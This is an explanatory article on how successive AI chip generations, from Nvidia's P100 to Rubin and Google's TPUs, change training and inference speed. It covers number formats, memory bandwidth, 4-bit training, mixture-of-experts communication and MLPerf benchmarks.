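# How Compute Hardware Generations Affect Frontier AI Capability and Its Use in Sensitive Applications

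## What an AI chip generation is

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for video game graphics, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A chip generation is a family of accelerators that share one design. Nvidia names its generations after scientists. Hopper, whose main chip is the H100, came out in 2022, followed by Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026.

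Chipmakers make large claims about each release. Nvidia projects that, compared with Blackwell, Rubin will let a developer train a large model in the same time with a quarter as many chips, and run a model at a tenth of the cost. Such claims matter outside the chip industry because developers train and run frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) on these chips, and governments use some of those models in defence, intelligence and policing. Better chip specifications affect those government uses only indirectly.

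### What an accelerator does

A neural network is mostly a set of stored numbers, called parameters, and running it is mostly a matter of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. For example, a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs might have parameters that form a table with the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4). If the inputs are 5 and 6, the first output is 2×5 + 3×6 = 28 and the second is 1×5 + 4×6 = 29. A real layer does the same with thousands of inputs and outputs.

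Each multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ FLOP, because each of the n² results needs n multiplications and about as many additions. For matrices with 8,192 rows, that is about 1.1 trillion FLOP. No result depends on another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor has a few dozen cores, though each is more flexible. At their highest rates, Nvidia's P100 of 2016 would need about 52 milliseconds for this multiplication, and a Rubin chip would need about 0.27 milliseconds.

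Accelerators do this work in both training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters. For a language model, the chips take in text as tokens (words or parts of words), predict each next token, measure the error, and work backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, with thousands of chips sharing the job and constantly exchanging results. Inference runs the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. A typical language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read parameters from memory again for each one. Inference speed therefore often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch numbers than on how fast it can multiply them.

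### The parts that change

A new generation is a bundle of changes, and the parts do not improve in step.

The arithmetic units changed most sharply in 2017, when Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix in one step. Nvidia's P100 datasheet (2016) lists 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the previous chip, the P100, and Nvidia's V100 datasheet (2018) lists 125 trillion for the V100, which has 640 tensor cores. Later chips have far more transistors available for such units. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The industry counts the package as one chip.

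A number format sets how many bits store each number. More bits give more precision but need more storage and computation, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on more than 180 accelerators. Halving the bits usually doubles the number of calculations a chip can do per second. The H100 added an 8-bit floating-point format, and Nvidia gave it circuitry and software that choose between 8 and 16 bits in each layer of a model. Blackwell added a 4-bit format, which allows only 16 different values, so rounding error becomes a concern.

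A chip's memory has a capacity and a bandwidth, which is the amount of data the chip can move per second between its memory and its arithmetic units. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, more than two H100s can hold, but 50 GB at 4 bits. A newer chip can have less memory bandwidth than its predecessor. Google's latest training chip, the TPU 8t, has 12.5% more capacity than the chip it replaces but 11.5% less bandwidth, apparently to cut costs, according to Tom's Hardware.

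Links carry data between chips. Nvidia's NVLink moves 160 GB per second per chip on the P100, 900 on the H100, 1,800 on Blackwell and 3,000 on Rubin.

Faster links have also changed what customers buy. A typical H100 server held eight GPUs. With Blackwell, Nvidia made a whole rack its flagship product. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled cabinet, and Nvidia describes the linked GPUs as acting like "a single, massive GPU". Some advertised gains therefore come from comparing a rack of 72 linked GPUs with a collection of smaller servers, rather than one chip with another.

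### Seven generations from 2016 to 2026

The table below gives each chip's peak performance, the highest rate on its specification sheet, in trillions of operations per second. A chip would reach this rate only if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Real workloads run below it because the units have to wait for data.

| Chip (generation) | Release | Peak rate, 16-bit | Peak rate, lowest precision | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
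|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 21.2 | 21.2 (16-bit) | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 300 W |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 16 or 32 GB | 0.90 TB/s | 300 W |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 312 | 1,248 (4-bit, whole numbers) | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
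| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2,500 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1,800 W or more |

Besides the sources already named, the figures come from Nvidia's A100 datasheet (2021), an earlier Nvidia datasheet with the A100's 4-bit rate, and Nvidia's page on the GB300. Nvidia gives Blackwell figures for a pair of chips or for a rack, so the table shows them divided by 2 or 72. Up to the GB300, the release years and 16-bit rates match Epoch AI's hardware data to within rounding. Nvidia's Blackwell pages don't list power per chip, so the GB200's power figure comes from Verda, a cloud company, and the GB300's from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

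All the rates are "dense", meaning they exclude the speedup from skipping zeros, which advertised rates often include. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip zeros in matrices where a fixed share of the numbers are zero. Nvidia lists a second, "sparse" rate for such matrices, usually twice the dense one, though it says the feature helps inference more readily than training. The H100's product page lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with an asterisk, because that is the sparse rate. The dense rate is half that, 989 trillion. Mixing the two kinds of rate also distorts comparisons between generations. Tom's Hardware gives Rubin a fivefold gain over Blackwell in inference, but this compares Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate of 50,000 trillion with Blackwell's dense 10,000 trillion. If both rates are dense, the gain is 3.5 times.

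Over the ten years from the P100 to Rubin, the 16-bit rate rose about 190-fold (about 69% a year), bandwidth 26-fold, memory 18-fold and power at least sixfold. Epoch AI finds slower growth of 36% a year across all makers, measuring 16-bit arithmetic without tensor cores. How much a new chip improves depends on the chip, the number format and the component measured. The GB300 has the same 16-bit rate and bandwidth as the GB200, and Nvidia raised only its 4-bit rate and its memory, each by roughly half. Rubin has 1.6 times the GB200's 16-bit rate, 2.4 times its bandwidth and 3.5 times its 4-bit rate.

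The figures in Rubin's row are also the least settled. Nvidia reported in July 2026 that CoreWeave had become the first AI cloud company to get a Rubin rack working. In a June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia promised 22 terabytes (TB) per second of memory bandwidth and an NVLink speed of 3.6 TB per second. It has since cut these to 19.2 and 3 TB per second, as *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October, but left the computing rates unchanged. Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts per chip in the June datasheet's test notes, while Tom's Hardware relayed an unofficial report of 2,300 watts.

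Other makers follow their own schedules. The rates below for AMD, Amazon and Huawei come from Epoch AI's data, whose latest entry dates from October 2025, so they do not cover chips released in 2026.

- Google has two main eighth-generation TPUs: the 8t for training, with 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 216 GB of memory, and the 8i for inference, with 10,100 trillion and 288 GB, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.
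- AMD's competitor to Rubin is the Instinct MI455X, with a projected power of about 1,700 watts; its MI325X of 2024 reaches 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.
- Amazon's Trainium2, from December 2024, reaches about 670 trillion at 16 bits.
- Huawei's Ascend 920, from October 2025, reaches about 900 trillion at 16 bits, a little less than the H100 of three years before.

### Units for comparing chips and data centres

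FLOP is a count of operations, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Chip makers write the rate as "FLOPS", so a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion operations per second. A model's compute is the total number of operations used to train or run it. An H100 working at its 16-bit peak for a full day would supply about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Chips with different number formats are hard to rank by rate alone. US export rules therefore use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per number. For the H100 at 16 bits, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits (1,979 × 8), because the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Rubin's product is higher at 4 bits (35,000 × 4 = 140,000) than at 16 bits (4,000 × 16 = 64,000). The rules count the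 highest value, so Rubin's TPP is almost nine times the H100's, but its peak rate is only about four times as high for a developer who needs 16-bit arithmetic.

Analysts use H100-equivalents to add up the computing capacity of data centres that contain a mix of chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A data centre with newer chips needs fewer of them to reach the same total, since one GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s at 16 bits. Like TPP, this ratio depends on the number format.

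### From the chip to sensitive use

A use of AI is sensitive if error or abuse can endanger lives, rights or security. The main fields are weapons, intelligence, cyber operations, biology and surveillance. The term describes what people do with a model, which may itself be ordinary. For example, a model that summarises contracts for a law firm can also summarise intercepted messages for a spy agency.

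Some features of new chips directly affect sensitive uses. The H100 was the first accelerator with what Nvidia calls confidential computing, hardware that isolates a customer's model and data while the chip works on them, and Nvidia has extended this to a full rack with Rubin. Google has also announced the TPU 8tx, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes as a chip for "regulated enterprises and governments" that run AI next to their most sensitive data. These features make it easier to trust a machine with secrets, but they do not make a model more capable.

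Any larger effect runs through a chain of five links, and a gain can shrink or grow at each one. For example, if a chip is twice as fast but buyers order half as many, they add no more computing power than before.

1. Faster chip: the new generation has higher peak rates, more memory or quicker links than the one before.
2. Faster real work: developers train the same model in less time, or serve more users with each chip.
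3. More total computing: buyers install enough of the new chips to raise the amount of computing available to the whole field or to its leading companies.
4. More capable models: developers turn the additional computing into models that succeed at tasks where earlier ones failed.
5. Wider sensitive use: armed forces, government agencies, companies or criminals use those models in sensitive fields where they previously used weaker ones or none.

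## Why newer chips run AI work faster

A job gains most from a newer chip that speeds up whatever takes the most time in that job, whether arithmetic, moving data to and from memory, or communication between chips. Higher peak arithmetic speed helps most in training and in serving many users at once, and hardly helps when a model writes text for a single user.

### Where the extra arithmetic comes from

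Nvidia's highest advertised speed for a single chip rose about 5,000-fold, from 3.9 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, a Blackwell chip, in 2024. In a talk at the US National Academies, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, split the gain into five factors that multiply to 4,800 (Dally 2024, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*).

| Source of the gain | Factor |
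|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number (from 32 to 4) | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once, such as those for tensor cores | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing (from the 28- to the 4-nanometre process) | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Larger chips | 2 |

Manufacturing and chip size, which supply the extra transistors, account for only a sixfold gain in this breakdown. Further gains from either are also getting harder to achieve. Blackwell already joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print.

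Tensor cores save the effort of handling instructions. An ordinary instruction makes the chip multiply two numbers and add a third. In Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching the instruction and its inputs takes 30. A tensor core instruction has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic, so the share of energy that goes into arithmetic rises from about 5% to almost 80%. The first tensor cores did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle on blocks of four by four numbers, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

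Using shorter numbers gave the largest gain, because their circuits are smaller and more of them fit on a chip. The gains from this are running out, since 4-bit numbers can't be shortened much further. Dally still expected another tenfold improvement in efficiency from using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data.

Newer chips are faster partly because they draw more power. Dally estimates that energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the 12 years, which implies that power per chip rose about fourfold. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported that efficiency doubled every two years. Progress at 16 bits has since been slower. Rubin's 16-bit rate is four times the H100's, but it draws at least 2.6 times as much power, so it does at most 1.6 times as much work per watt, a gain of about 12% a year. When each chip runs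 at its lowest precision, Rubin does almost seven times as much work per watt as the H100.

### The long-run trend

Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance grows 36% a year, which means it doubles every 2.3 years. At that rate, chips would have become about 18 times faster between April 2016, when Nvidia released the P100, and August 2025, when it released Blackwell Ultra. The gain between those two chips varies widely depending on which number formats are compared.

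| Arithmetic compared | P100 (trillion per second) | Blackwell Ultra (trillion per second) | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit on both, without tensor cores | 11 | 80 | 7 times | 24% |
| 16-bit on both, with tensor cores on the newer chip | 21.2 | 2,500 | 118 times | 66% |
| 16-bit on the older chip, 4-bit on the newer | 21.2 | 15,000 | about 700 times | about 100% |

Even within one chip, speed depends on the number format. The H100's ordinary units do 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate on tensor cores. Epoch AI tracks ordinary and tensor arithmetic separately, so its 36% figure excludes the gain from moving work to tensor cores.

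Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT object to that separation and to giving rarely used chips the same weight as the dominant ones. Counting tensor cores and looking only at Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year, they find that dense 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62% a year. They are just as critical of "Huang's law", a faster rate named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it compares 16-bit rates on old chips with 4-bit rates on new ones. The MIT figure is the better guide for frontier AI because developers run nearly all their large matrix multiplications on tensor cores.

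Memory has improved much more slowly than calculation speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory capacity and bandwidth grew about 23% a year, doubling only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. As a result, newer chips can often calculate faster than their memory can supply data.

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular job. In the form used in *GQLA* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, it is:

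attainable speed = the lower of (peak performance) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a job does for each byte it reads from memory. Attainable speed rises with this number until it levels off at peak performance. The point where it levels off, called the ridge, equals peak performance divided by memory bandwidth. For the H100 at 16 bits, this is 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Memory limits the speed of jobs below the ridge, and the arithmetic units limit the speed of jobs above it.

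To write one token for one user, an H100 running a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters must read all 16 GB of them from memory. It does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, which works out to one operation per byte. Because the chip can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, it can do at most 3.35 trillion operations per second on this task, about a third of 1% of its peak. Reading the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic alone would take 0.016 milliseconds, so the user gets at most about 210 tokens per second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double that limit, but doubling the chip's peak performance would not change it.

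If the same chip generates text for 512 users at once, it reads each parameter once and uses it for 512 tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives that, with 16-bit parameters, the operations per byte equal the number of tokens processed together. The chip therefore does 512 operations per byte, which is above the ridge. The arithmetic takes 8.3 milliseconds, longer than the 4.8 needed to read the parameters, so the arithmetic units limit the speed. Each user gets about 120 tokens per second, but the chip produces almost 62,000 in total, about 300 times as many as before.

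The table repeats both calculations for four chips, using the specifications given earlier.

| Chip | Ridge, in operations per byte (16-bit) | Shortest time per token, one user | Shortest time per token, 512 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 153 | 7.8 ms | 26 ms |
| H100 | 295 | 4.8 ms | 8.3 ms |
| GB200 | 313 | 2.0 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Rubin | 208 | 0.8 ms | 2.0 ms |

The H100 serves a single user 1.6 times as fast as the A100 and a large batch 3.2 times as fast. Rubin serves a single user 2.4 times as fast as the GB200 but a large batch only 1.6 times as fast, because Nvidia raised memory bandwidth more than 16-bit arithmetic speed. The GB300 would take the same time as the GB200 in both cases. Its higher 4-bit speed helps only jobs that use 4-bit arithmetic and do enough of it per byte moved from memory.

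Short number formats also help the single user, but here the gain comes entirely from moving fewer bytes. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, the same model takes up about 4.5 GB, and a GB200 could read it in 0.56 milliseconds instead of 2.0.

When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together, which it can't do when writing an answer. Training has the same advantage. Prompt reading and training can both do hundreds or thousands of operations per byte moved to or from memory, so they benefit most from higher peak performance.

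The batch calculation leaves out the time a chip takes to read each conversation's cache, which stores numbers computed from earlier tokens so that the model need not compute them again. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) adds the size of this cache to that of the parameters when it calculates the shortest time per token. In a model with 32 layers, each storing 8 pairs of 128-number lists per token, the cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. For 512 users with 500 tokens each, this comes to 34 GB, which an H100 takes 10 milliseconds to read. Reading memory then limits speed again, and a larger batch doesn't help because each user adds a separate cache to read.

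*PAPI* (2025) shows both effects on an A100 with a 30-billion-parameter model. The chip checked 8 guessed tokens per user at a time, so each reading of the parameters served 128 tokens with 16 users and 256 with 32. The A100's ridge in that test was about 161. As predicted, multiplications with the parameters were limited by memory up to 16 users and by arithmetic above 32. Attention, the step that uses the cache, was limited by memory at every batch size. Developers therefore try to shrink the cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced it to 70 kilobytes per token in its DeepSeek-V3 model, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

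The roofline also shows why chips can't be ranked by a single number. Nvidia made the H800 and later the H20 for China, under US export limits. According to *GQLA*, the H20-3e, a version of the H20, has about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, and its ridge is only about 31 operations per byte. It would be much slower than the H800 at training but has a higher speed limit when serving a single user.

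Real chips fall short of the roofline. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared an H100 with an L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip with less than half the bandwidth, on 32-bit arithmetic for 32 sequences at once. By the roofline, the H100 should have been faster, but the L40S was. The multiplications were too small to split into enough pieces to keep the chips busy. The roofline is best read as an upper limit, and a new chip with a higher limit may need new software to get near it.

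### Training with 4-bit numbers

Arithmetic speed usually limits training, so developers would benefit from the high 4-bit rates of Blackwell and Rubin, provided the model still learns. Rounding makes this difficult, because a 4-bit number in Nvidia's formats can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Many numbers in training are far smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero.

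The remedy is to let a block of neighbouring numbers share a scaling factor. In NVFP4, Nvidia's format, each block has 16 numbers. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the factor is 0.005, and the chip stores 0.03 as 6. It stores 0.011, which is 2.2 times the factor, as 2, and reads it back as 0.010. A value of 0.001 still becomes zero. MXFP4, an open industry format, uses blocks of 32 numbers, and its factors can only be powers of two. For a block with the same largest number, it would have to use 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the chip would store the largest number as 4 and the 6 would go unused. NVFP4 also has a second, 32-bit factor for the whole matrix.

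Scaling alone is not enough. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) adds four measures.

- Some layers stay at higher precision. Nvidia recommends about 15% of the layers that multiply by parameters, mostly at the end of the network. The master copy of the parameters stays at 32 bits, so that small corrections can add up.
- Rounding of the gradients, which show how each parameter should change, is random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 once out of five, so the average is right. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and the errors would build up.
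- Before rounding some matrices, the chip mixes each group of 16 numbers by adding and subtracting them in different combinations. This spreads one very large value over the whole group, where it would otherwise force a large scaling factor on its neighbours.
- Parameters share factors in square blocks of 16 by 16. The chip reads the matrix by rows when it makes a prediction and by columns when it works out corrections, and square blocks give the same rounded values both ways.

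Nvidia's researchers tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once with NVFP4 and once with 8-bit numbers. For most of the training, the 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse in coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%, but the researchers suspect the difference is noise. According to Nvidia's later *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), they had only simulated 4-bit rounding on 16-bit arithmetic, so the test measured accuracy but not speed.

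Closing a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of extra compute. In a smaller comparison in the same 2025 paper, an 8-billion-parameter model's final loss was 1.5% higher than its 16-bit counterpart's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. To match the NVFP4 model's loss, the MXFP4 model needed 36% more training data, and so about 36% more compute.

Later work has narrowed the gap. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Even with the improved method, the smaller model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used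 4 bits. Short trials are a poor guide to which method is best, because weaker methods often looked better at first and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

The largest published case of 4-bit training is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. For comparison, Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a full 16-bit version. The average gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions was below 0.4%. Training became unstable late in the run, but switching to 16 bits did not fix this, which suggests that the 4-bit numbers were not the cause. By the end of training, 7% of the parameters in the smaller *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) had gradients of exactly zero, partly because 4-bit rounding had turned very small values into zeros.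 Switching that model to 8 bits near the end improved its loss but not its test scores.

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, though some of Agrusa's co-authors work at a research institute in Austria. It suggests that 4-bit training works at large scale with some layers left at higher precision. A GB200's peak rate is four times as high at 4 bits as at 16, and a GB300's is six times as high, but *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training a 4-billion-parameter model only about 20% faster overall. If the multiplications done in 4 bits ran four times as fast, they had taken only about 22% of the original training time. The rest went to work that stayed at higher precision, such as updating the parameters. Larger models usually spend a larger share of training time on multiplication, so they may gain more.

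### Why mixture-of-experts models need fast links

Many frontier models are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their layers contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the chips must still hold all the parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 671 GB, several times the memory of one GB200, so developers spread the experts over many chips. A token in DeepSeek-V3 takes the following path through each mixture-of-experts layer.

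1. The chip serving the user holds the token as a list of about 7,000 numbers. The router scores 256 experts and picks 8. A ninth expert handles every token.
2. The chip sends a copy of the list to wherever each of the nine experts is. At 8 bits per number, each copy is about 7 kilobytes.
3. Each receiving chip multiplies the list by its expert's parameters, along with the lists of other users' tokens that need the same expert.
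4. The results travel back at 16 bits per number, about 14 kilobytes each, and the first chip adds them up with the weights the router chose.

The next layer cannot start until the results are back, and its router picks a new set of experts. With about 60 such layers, one token takes roughly 120 exchanges and about 11 megabytes of traffic. The exchange count comes from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, which covers a sister model.

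Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated how long it takes to send tokens to other chips and back. If each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, the round trip takes 121 microseconds per layer over a network link of 50 GB per second. Over the NVLink connections in a GB200 rack, which carry 900 GB per second in each direction, it takes 6.7 microseconds. If computation takes as long as communication, one user can get at most 67 tokens per second over the network and about 1,200 in the rack. They stress that the second figure is theoretical.

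A rack also helps mixture-of-experts models with the memory limit described above. In an ordinary model, every token in a batch uses every parameter the chip reads, but when a model chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert processes on average only one token in 32. If each chip serves 128 tokens at a time, eight chips serve 1,024, or 32 per expert, and spend most of their time reading parameters. Seventy-two chips serve 9,216, or 288 per expert, which is close to the GB200's ridge at 16 bits. Spreading the experts over more chips also leaves each chip more memory for users' caches.

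*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of spreading a newer DeepSeek model across more chips in a GB200 rack. Going from 8 chips to 64 cut the number of experts per chip from 48 to 6. With 128 tokens per chip, the time for one layer fell from 182 to 103 microseconds. With one token per chip, there was no gain, because each chip then reads only about as many experts as one token needs, however many it holds. For another large mixture-of-experts model, SemiAnalysis measured about three times as much peak output per chip on a rack as on an eight-chip server.

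The rack's advantage depends on keeping traffic inside it. A Blackwell chip can send 900 GB per second to any other chip in the rack but only about 100 GB per second to chips outside it. Inside the rack, chips can also write directly into each other's memory. Uneven demand for experts reduces the benefit, because a layer finishes only when its busiest chip does. When Li and colleagues simulated strongly uneven choices of experts with 1,024 tokens per chip, the busiest chip had up to 1.9 times an equal share of the work, and the layer took 50–70% longer.

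Faster links alone cannot bring the time chips spend exchanging data close to zero. Li and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, found that with one token per chip, sending the data would take less than a microsecond, but a round trip took 17 microseconds with their software and 48 with DeepSeek's. The chips spent most of that time signalling to each other and waiting. Rubin's faster NVLink will therefore help large batches more than small ones, for which better software may save more time than faster links.

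## How training speed is measured

A chipmaker can publish a chip's peak performance before anyone has trained a model on it. Two other measures, utilisation and time to train, show how fast training is in practice. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. Time to train is how long a given set of chips takes to bring a model to a given quality. It depends on utilisation and on how much data the model needs to reach that quality.

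### Utilisation

The usual formula is:

utilisation = useful operations per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

Useful operations are the ones the model's mathematics requires. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, but the recomputed operations don't count as useful. Training a language model takes about 6 useful operations per parameter per token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out the corrections to the parameters.

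Meta published more about the training of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, than most developers do about their models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and reported about 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip at that scale. The H100's dense 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so utilisation was 400 ÷ 989, or about 40%. Meta's figures range from 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts.

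The 16,384 H100s would have finished the training run in 27 days at their peak rate, but would need 67 days at 400 trillion operations per second each, which is about 40% of peak. The other 60% of their capacity was lost to waiting for data or used for work that doesn't count as useful.

Utilisation depends on which peak rate is used in the formula. With the H100's advertised sparse rate, Meta's 40% would be 20%. The peak rate also depends on the number format. A GB300's peak is six times as high at 4 bits as at 16, so if a developer switches from 16 bits to 4 and training runs three times as fast, utilisation halves. A new chip can therefore train much faster even when its utilisation is low.

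Chips with the same peak arithmetic rate can also train models at different speeds. Krai, a British benchmarking company, fine-tuned the same model (trained it further for a narrower task) on two Nvidia Hopper-generation chips with practically equal peak rates, the GH200 and the H200. The job took 30–35% longer on the GH200. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of statements from companies that took part in a benchmark, Krai attributes the difference largely to power, as the GH200 drew about 510 watts during training and the H200 about 700.

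### How MLPerf Training works

Few developers publish utilisation figures for their current models. The main public source on training speed is MLPerf Training, a set of tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium that has recently released results about every six months. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* describes most of the test procedure.

1. MLCommons fixes a model, a dataset and a quality target. In the Llama 3.1 405B test, which MLCommons (2025) introduced in version 5.0, the model trains on a collection of web text called C4 until its error in predicting the next token falls to a set level.
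2. An entrant trains the model on its own system and measures the time until the model reaches the target.
3. The entrant repeats the run a set number of times, because training involves chance. The fastest and slowest runs drop out, and the result is the average of the rest. If five runs took 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 9.0 minutes, the result would be 8.2.
4. If a model got to the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference version normally needs, MLCommons adjusts the time to the expected number of passes. Luck in learning then doesn't count as speed.
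5. The entrant submits its code and a description of the system along with the times. Other entrants can examine them and object before MLCommons publishes the results. MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates a result after publication, and it keeps a public log of the changes.

Even after averaging, MLCommons puts the remaining variation at very roughly 5% in either direction for most tests and 2.5% for those with images.

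Entrants choose between a closed division, where they must use the same model as the reference version so that results compare hardware and software, and an open division, where they may change the model or how it trains. Results also fall into three availability categories. "Available" systems contain only parts that customers can buy or rent, "preview" systems must qualify as available by the next round, and the third category covers experimental and internal hardware.

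Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) used the open division to show how much the training method matters. It first trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, an early phase when the model's parameters change only in small steps, cut the time to 158 minutes. HPE then cut it to 50 minutes by also updating the parameters after smaller batches of text. The final run was faster because the model needed far less computation to reach the target, not because the chips were faster.

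Companies also publish unreviewed times, which they must label as such. For example, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares Rubin with the GB300 on one of MLPerf's tests of running trained models. A footnote marks the GB300 result as verified and the Rubin result as "subject to change pending peer review". An unverified time may well be correct, but only the company that published it has confirmed it.

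### Why the tests last minutes

In version 6.0 of the benchmark, in June 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GB300s. At their peak 4-bit speed, the chips could have done at most 3.6 × 10²² operations in that time, less than a thousandth of the number Meta used to train the original model.

A test this short can still measure speed because training repeats the same step for every batch of text. Each step takes about as long on the first day as in the third month, so a few minutes are enough to time them. A full run would cost millions of dollars per entry, so MLCommons looks for what one of its working group's leaders calls a "representative sliver" of training (MLCommons, 2026).

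A short test can't show how often a long run breaks down. Thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip can stop them all. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, most of them from hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because the system saved its progress often and restarted quickly. Losing 10% of the time would extend the 67-day run calculated above to about 75 days. At the same failure rate per chip, a four-minute test on 1,024 chips would be interrupted only about once in 700 runs. A new generation that was twice as fast but failed much more often could therefore perform better in MLPerf than in a long training run. The tests also leave out idle time between jobs and the cost of failed experiments.

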